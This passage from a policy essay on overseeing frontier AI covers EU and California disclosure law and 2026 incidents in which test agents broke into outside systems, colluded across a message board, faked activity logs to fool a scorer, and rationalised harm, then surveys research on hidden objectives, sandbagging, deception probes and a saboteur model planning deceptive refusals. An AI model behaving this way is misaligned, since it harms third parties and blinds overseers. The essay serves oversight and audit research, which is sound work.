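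Article 74 also leaves a gap for neural networks, whose behaviour depends more on their weights than on their code. The Act does let the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems examine the trained model and its parameters, but again only as a last resort. The EU's general product safety rules also let national authorities acquire a product under a false identity and reverse-engineer it. An authority that tests a system as an ordinary customer does not need the developer's cooperation, and the developer cannot prepare a special version for it.

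Nobody will know for some time how authorities interpret these conditions. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the European Commission, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Until the rules apply, authorities have no requirements to assess the code against.

### The dispute over confidentiality

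Article 78 requires everyone who enforces the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Gauci argues that the article favours secrecy over oversight. This criticism is stronger for oversight by the public than for oversight by regulators.

Article 78 governs what officials do with information once they have it, and does not let a developer withhold anything from a regulator because it is secret. But it limits officials to requesting data that is "strictly necessary", a phrase a developer could cite to contest a broad request. Officials must also delete the data when they no longer need it, which could make it difficult to re-examine an old model after an accident.

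Article 78 offers very little to everyone else. It refers to exceptions in the EU's trade secrets law, which protect people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, so a whistleblower may have a defence. But it has no procedure for a journalist, a researcher or a person harmed by a system to ask an authority to weigh their interest against the developer's. The CJEU requires authorities or courts to weigh these interests when a credit agency claims a trade secret.

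The 2026 regulation addresses part of this criticism. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company identify the business secrets in each document, justify each claim and supply a version others can read. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, after giving the company at least a week to object. These rules are close to the rebuttable approach that Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

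However, the regulation mainly benefits the accused developer. It gives the developer a right to see the evidence against it, which may include confidential documents from competitors or customers. A small number of the developer's outside lawyers and experts can read these documents in full, under terms similar to an American protective order. In Flores v. Stanford, people who believed a score had harmed them used such an order to see the company's secrets, but the EU regulation gives no equivalent right to people who believe they were harmed. Its rules on secrecy claims also cover only information the Commission obtains for proceedings against a developer, so they may never apply to a Model Report that the Commission files without opening proceedings.

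The EU is already more open about medicines, since the European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports. Article 78 does not clearly rule out a similar policy for Model Reports, although some details, such as how to get past a model's safeguards, would have to stay secret for reasons other than trade secrecy.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Many trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand source code. Negotiators wrote these clauses mainly to stop countries from making foreign companies hand over their technology as a condition of entering a market. The clauses can also affect regulators, depending on what exceptions they contain.

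| Agreement | What it bans | Exceptions that matter to regulators |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP (Pacific countries and Britain) | Demanding source code as a condition of import, sale or use | None specifically for investigations, but it does not cover software for critical infrastructure |
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada) | The same, and also covers algorithms expressed in the code | Regulators and courts can demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or case |
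| EU–Japan | Requiring access to source code | Courts and competition authorities in some cases, plus general exceptions, for example to protect health |
| EU–United Kingdom | Requiring access to source code | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting the safety of users online |
| EU–New Zealand | Requiring access to source code | Regulators can demand it to check compliance with the law, including rules against bias |

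The newer exceptions tend to be wider. The agreement with New Zealand, which took effect in 2024, would clearly allow a request under Article 74. The 2019 agreement with Japan does not mention regulators like the AI Office, so the EU would probably have to rely on the general exceptions and show that its request was necessary. It could point out that the Act allows access to the code of high-risk systems only after other checks have proved insufficient.

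The clauses are a bigger obstacle to a standing rule that every developer must deposit its code before selling a product. They were written to prevent such conditions of sale, and the rule would not fit an exception for specific investigations. A regulator could run into this problem if it wanted to find undocumented functions by reading all the code in a field, as the FDA once hoped to do with infusion pumps.

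It is also uncertain whether the clauses protect weights, since most of the agreements predate models for which the difference between code and weights matters. A country that wanted to shield its developers could argue that weights are part of the software, and the EU could answer that the clauses mention only source code.

For now, source-code clauses in trade agreements are unlikely to stop the AI Office from examining the leading models. Most of these models come from American companies, and the August 2025 joint statement on trade between the EU and the United States has no such clause. Only governments can bring a case under trade agreements like these, so a developer that objected to a request would have to persuade its own government to act. The United States has also become less supportive of source-code clauses. In October 2023 it withdrew its support for one in talks at the World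 Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology at home, and the text negotiators published in 2024 did not include one.

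## California's disclosure law and the AI agent incidents of 2026

California relies almost entirely on documents, whereas the European Commission can demand to examine a model when documents don't answer its questions. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and risk summaries, and bans false statements about the gravest risks. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents came to light in the summer of 2026, outsiders could compare what the companies had written with what their models had done.

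### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These developers must produce four kinds of document.

| Document | Main contents | Deadline | Who receives it |
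|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | How the developer assesses catastrophic risks, chooses safeguards, protects its weights and responds to incidents | Review every year, and publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | Intended uses and restrictions, summaries of risk assessments, and the part outside evaluators played | By the time the developer releases a new model | The public |
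| Internal-use summary | Catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident notice | The date, a plain description and why the incident qualifies | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

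A system card can serve as the transparency report. A single incident counts as "catastrophic" only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

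The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them.

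Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. They must also keep the full text for five years. These requirements make it harder to leave something out without readers noticing.

SB 53 gives the state little access beyond the documents, with no right to query a model, inspect its weights or read its activity logs. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. The final law does protect employees who work on safety if they report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous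 reporting channel. These employees can tell the state which documents to ask for.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model working on its own with tools. Some of the exercises were mistakenly impossible to solve, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. Over several days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

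OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on another company, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. They had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the exercises. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats, and they wanted to get around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

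OpenAI's published framework gave readers little reason to expect strong safeguards in such a test. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in a field such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and only a model at the next level, "Critical", also needs them during development. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so SB 53 did not require a transparency report on it. The state could have learned about that model's risks from an internal-use summary, but those summaries are not public.

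The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI made other public statements that did cover testing, assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. This is a process claim, and if OpenAI made it, the known facts are strong evidence against it. The agents exchanged messages for days. OpenAI said in a conference presentation, cited by Wijk and colleagues, that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

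### Activity logs as evidence

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

These records let the investigators reconstruct who started the board, which agents assigned work and when the group turned to Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A functional description written before the test could not have contained any of this. Query access would not have replaced the logs either, because the behaviour came from hundreds of agents working together. The investigators also could not query the main model.

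But the agents had tampered with some of the logs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain faked records of what an agent did. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, but the investigators knew their automated search had missed some cases and could not rule out more skilful fakes. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their written reasoning, which probably made the tampering easier to find.

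The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". They spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

OpenAI decided which logs the investigators received and which dates they covered. The first visit lasted two days and covered a smaller set of transcripts. When Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data, and they significantly revised their report each time. An overseer that stopped after the first visit would have had a less accurate account without knowing it. The period they studied ended on 13 July, so it excluded a later attack in which agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

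At least one fact had a second source. Hugging Face reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts. A victim's records are valuable because the developer does not control them, although they can't show why the agents attacked.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their judgement calls were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called the terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. The comparison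 is fair, though OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone in, and the report is far more informative than anything SB 53 required the company to publish.

A full investigation would also ask how training produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*; the investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

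### Four incidents involving Claude

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case an outside testing company had set up a hacking exercise. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

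In September Anthropic published a much longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which it had engaged to investigate independently.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity. The strength of this evidence depends on how many incidents the search would miss. The search found all four known incidents again, but this is a weak test of whether it misses few, because a search that misses three in ten such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

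Anthropic's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. One reported that Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Another reported that Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details without permission. The cards showed that Claude sometimes rationalises and takes reckless shortcuts, but not that it would attack real companies in runs lasting ten hours or more.

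Anthropic did not know this either. Its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The company had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. Anthropic may therefore have written its risk summaries honestly and still left out the most important risk, an omission that a ban on false statements does not address.

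In September, Anthropic also corrected its July account of the incidents. It had described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and appeared to believe it. Anthropic now concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite strong evidence to the contrary, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

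In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

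This matters for anyone who relies on activity logs, because the transcript accurately records what Mythos 5 did, but the model's written reasoning is a poor guide to why. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

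### The British test and its replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. It had deliberately given agents internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, and had turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. According to *UK Cyber Test*, a post by the software security company Socket, 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

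In the most serious run, Mythos 5 created an account on a site where programmers share code and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

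People noticed these incidents in quite different ways, and in no case did a published description reveal one.

| Incident | First sign | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | The victim contacted OpenAI | Transcripts, the agents' message board and Hugging Face's records |
| Three Claude incidents, reported in July | Anthropic's review of stored test runs | Transcripts |
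| Claude incident of January 2026 | Anthropic's search for transcripts to share with METR | Transcripts |
| Agents in AISI's test | Unusual data transfers | Network monitoring and transcripts |

In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a study in which it replayed the scenario with Mythos 5. In some replays AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, which did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

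In an invented example, a model attacks in 40 of 100 replays when it knows nothing about the target, and in 40 of 100 when it has been told that the target is a real outsider. When asked about the attack in a separate conversation, the model calls it harmful 90 times out of 100. That 90% rate measures whether the model can recognise harm. To learn whether that recognition affects what the model does, an overseer has to compare the two attack rates, which are the same here.

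A developer could truthfully write in a system card that this model "understands that attacking third parties is wrong", and an overseer with query access could confirm this by asking the model. Both would be wrong to conclude that the model avoids such attacks. Similarly, when developers write a document setting out the values they want a model to have, training may teach the model to describe those values accurately without making it act on them.

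Another possible explanation for the replays is that Mythos 5 discounted AISI's statement that the person was real, as it discounted evidence in Anthropic's tests. It might then hold the value but too readily decide that it doesn't apply. The difference would matter to a developer trying to fix the model, but either way, the model's answers are a poor basis for predicting what it will do.

A model's stated concerns sometimes match its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was within the exercise's scope. When Anthropic restarted the model with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An overseer can therefore test a model's stated value by changing the relevant fact and measuring whether the model's behaviour changes. The overseer needs query access and, ideally, a transcript of a real incident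 to start from.

The results for newer models are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer Claude models also attacked less in AISI's replays, but they more often said they were being tested. A model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

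In its October assessment of the British incident, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In July, the company had been more willing to accept the model's explanation.

### Whether the law required a report

SB 53 may not have required developers to report any of these incidents. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of weights or a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, but no investigator reported damage close to that scale.

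The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. In the British test, the model tried to deceive a stranger rather than its developer.

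The Hugging Face case comes closer to being a reportable incident, because the agents faked records of their own actions and ExploitGym was a test of hacking, not deception. But in the cases investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could dispute whether the scorer was part of OpenAI's controls and how much the behaviour raised catastrophic risk. The state would need the activity logs to settle this, but the developer holds them and decides first whether it has anything to report. Incident notices are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether a company has sent one.

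### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State officials used older powers to get more evidence. In August, 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

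On 16 November California sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's claims yet, and other sources support only some of them.

| Statement | Where it comes from |
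|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | The outside investigators found this in the logs |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | An admission to the state, according to the complaint |
| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before | An allegation. OpenAI has said that a model gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June, but not whether staff noticed at the time |
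| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | An allegation |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | An allegation |

The figure of 80 is the most striking example of what a subpoena can add, but "lost control" still needs a definition, since it could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another break-in. The state wanted details of all the incidents and complains that OpenAI instead sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the subpoena produced mostly more descriptions. In a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over the underlying records.

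The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law can cover misleading statements to customers and breaches of other laws, and it can apply whether or not the attack meets SB 53's definition of an incident.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide, is using similar powers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports at the end of September that the FTC's probe of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.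 These are requests for evidence, not accusations. Testimony could be especially useful because investigators can ask witnesses about matters no document mentions.

### The case for disclosure law

SB 53 can make it easier to hold a developer responsible for an incident once somebody has uncovered it, though the law did not uncover the 2026 incidents. A state that accuses a company of carelessness normally has to establish what a careful company would have done. If the company has published a framework, the state can compare the company's conduct with the commitments in it. A large developer that broke its commitments can be fined even if it was sincere when it made them.

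California's case against OpenAI shows why a written record is useful, because part of the case rests on what the company told the public about monitoring and secure test environments. If OpenAI had said nothing, the state could still have argued that the tests were dangerous, but not that the company had misled anyone about them. SB 53 requires developers to make statements on the topics it lists, including how they manage catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

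Anthropic's system cards have been useful in the same way. Because they had described milder cases, readers can assess the company's claim that the 2026 incidents were worse examples of known problems rather than a new kind of problem. Readers can also ask why the company did not test for more severe cases after seeing the warning signs.

The record's usefulness depends on how specific its commitments are. The law lists the topics that a framework must cover but leaves the level of detail largely to the developer. A promise to isolate every test agent from the internet and review every alert within a day would be much easier to check than a promise to "monitor agents appropriately." California could require developers to make commitments this specific without asking for any code or weights.

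The comparison also needs evidence of what the company did. SB 53 makes developers keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for activity logs. Anthropic could identify its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts.

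## Experiments on finding hidden objectives with different levels of access

Logs and replays helped investigators understand the incidents of 2026 afterwards, but an overseer would rather know beforehand whether a model has a hidden objective. This is a goal that influences the model's behaviour and that the model conceals from its developer and users. Since 2025 researchers have studied the problem by training hidden objectives into models and asking auditors who haven't been told the objectives to find them. Because the researchers know what they trained into each model, they can measure how much each kind of access helps.

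### Why more tests may not help

"This model has no hidden objective" is the hardest absence claim to check, because a hidden objective can itself affect the test results. New York's DNA software ran its undocumented function whether or not anyone was testing it, but a model that conceals an objective may behave well in every test and leave the same record as a model without one.

Suppose an overseer is 80% confident that a model has no hidden objective. Models without one always pass the overseer's tests. Among models that have one, half conceal it perfectly and always pass, while the other half have a 10% chance of failing each test. If the model passes ten tests, the overseer's confidence should rise to about 86%. After 100 tests it should be 89%, and after a million it should still be 89%.

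The first hundred tests rule out nearly all the careless models, so further tests add little. In general, if a share *c* of the models with hidden objectives conceal them perfectly, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 2 in this example. To learn more, the overseer needs evidence that a model cannot control so easily, such as its training data or its internal activity.

### Anthropic's auditing game

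The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when no user would want it.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it in a slightly simpler form on an openly available model. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes. Further training then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The model also exploited the few that the researchers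 had left out of this stage, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits. Finally, the researchers trained it to hide what it was doing. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws in the training process, so hiding the objective was also a way of pursuing it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The successful teams' evidence included the model's answers to unusual prompts, passages in the training data, and results from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can try to label.

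Four teams are very few, so this result does not prove that auditors need deep access, though it is often cited as proof. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show which of them mattered. The training data made the biases unusually easy to find because it contained written descriptions of them. A developer whose model picked up an objective by accident would probably have no such documents.

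People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents as the auditors. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent with access to chat, training data and internal activity found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal workings) and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

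Marks and colleagues found two query methods that sometimes got past the concealment. Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples. Having it continue a text that describes "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. At these rates, an auditor who takes 100 samples with the first method, or ten with the second, has about a 70% chance of getting at least one revealing answer.

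But in the replication, both methods almost completely stopped working once the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. An auditor who tries them on an unfamiliar model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model has no hidden objective or was trained more thoroughly to hide it. The researchers did find an internal component that became active when the model exploited a bias. However, they knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the component would have helped a team that didn't.

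### Audits that did well with queries

Query access is enough to catch some badly misaligned models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran a lightweight form of Anthropic's pre-release audit. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and Bowman had two hours to review the results.

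Bowman classified all five models correctly, which would happen about 3% of the time by random guessing. He put the chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97%. The AI agent alone would have caught only one of them. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages and the agent's summary did not show it. An overseer who receives only a developer's summary of such an audit could miss a saboteur that the raw transcripts would expose.

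The researchers had not trained these models to hide, as the word "overt" in the title indicates, but one model came close to doing so. When an employee pressed it to release another model without permission, it refused, after writing in its reasoning that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. A well-behaved model would also have refused, so only the written reasoning revealed the motive.

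*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, using models that do conceal their behaviour. The researchers trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

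| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

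The three best tools all work through queries, and the tools that used internal activity did worse. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up that clue and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

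Part of the difference comes from the agent rather than the access. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and it sometimes failed to follow up a good clue from an internal tool. Adjusting models to be more honest made them confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. A stronger agent might get more out of the same tools.

The best tools also require more than a chat window, because the auditor has to control the exact text the model receives, including the hidden markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A regulator that negotiates for "query access" without specifying this control could end up with the 35.5% version.

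No tool worked well on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been directly penalised in training for confessing. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models most resemble a future model with a real hidden objective, so an overseer cannot simply pick the success rate that applies.

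### Models that hide their abilities

A model can also hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. This would undermine any safety rule that depends on tests of dangerous abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that AISI ran with other researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the sandbagging models.

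In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one model out of five correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three honest models was sandbagging, and they named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They classified two out of five correctly, still below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average.

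The auditors failed even though they had the weights throughout, so access alone does not guarantee a good audit. The task was also hard, because the other team had designed the sandbaggers to escape detection and had given two of the honest models strange habits, such as switching languages. One team of auditors and five models are too few to establish a general success rate, and a model that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch.

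Retraining was still useful, because both sandbaggers performed at their full ability after training on a single correct answer to a test question. Some honest models improved too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A regulator assessing how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof. It can retrain the model briefly, test it again and base its decision on the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now, though they warn that retraining may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

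### Probes for deception

Auditors can also look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Here the *a*'s are the activations and the *w*'s are the probe's weights. Researchers choose the weights by training the probe on examples to score deceptive text higher than honest text. They then set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

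*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reports the most widely cited results. Given a random deceptive response and a random honest one, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the test. (Northpointe reported 68% for COMPAS on the same measure.) When the threshold was set so that 1% of ordinary conversations triggered false alarms, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

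Those error rates would still be a problem in everyday use. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's responses is deceptive and the probe monitors a million responses. It catches about 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are genuine. False alarms are much less of a problem for an auditor who examines a few hundred suspicious transcripts, because deception is more common among them.

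The test cases also limit what the figures can show. Researchers had set up the situations so that they knew when the model was deceiving someone, for instance by concealing insider trading. A probe can learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples. In AISI's game, the deception probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers but also reacted to harmless quirks such as double negatives. The auditors did not know when to trust the probes and mostly ignored them. A probe also detects deception only while it is happening, so it may find nothing in a model whose hidden objective has not yet given it a reason to lie.

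*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of how a model's internal activity can reveal information that its answers do not. A model refused to answer a question, but its activations contained strong signals for "female", the secret it was keeping. The auditors had some information about the kind of secret to look for, which an overseer looking for an unknown objective would not have.

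More internal access does not always improve audit results. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes for three kinds of audit, varying the number of layers each probe could access, the number of queries it could use and its size.

| Task | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger probe |
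| Detecting that a developer has passed off the response to one input as the response to another | Access to internal layers |
| Detecting lies by four language models | Access to the layer nearest the output, with little gain from others |

The result for group differences supports O'Neil's view that an auditor can check for discrimination without knowing how a system works. Access to a single layer provided most of the benefit in detecting lies. More layers did not always help with kinds of lie missing from the probe's training examples, but a larger probe did.

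A developer could therefore offer an auditor the activations from one layer and keep the weights secret. The auditor would then have to trust that the activations were genuine, which is similar to the problem in the second row of the table. Goyal and colleagues tested that task only on small classifiers they had trained themselves, so we don't yet know whether the method would expose a developer that tampered with the outputs of a large language model.

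### Comparing versions saved during training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies one kind of hidden objective using checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved during training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work. The model may learn to do what its developer intends, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

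The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. Describing the grader in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not have believed the description or might have recognised that it was being tested.

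| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the late checkpoint chose what the grader rewarded, and its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. An auditor who saw only the column in which the grader rewards honesty would have concluded that the model became more honest during training, because the rate at which it broke its promise fell from 24% to 9%.

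In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader when invented documents described a conflict between the grader and somebody else. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and developers, their effect changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This is evidence against the explanation that late checkpoints simply absorb invented documents better.

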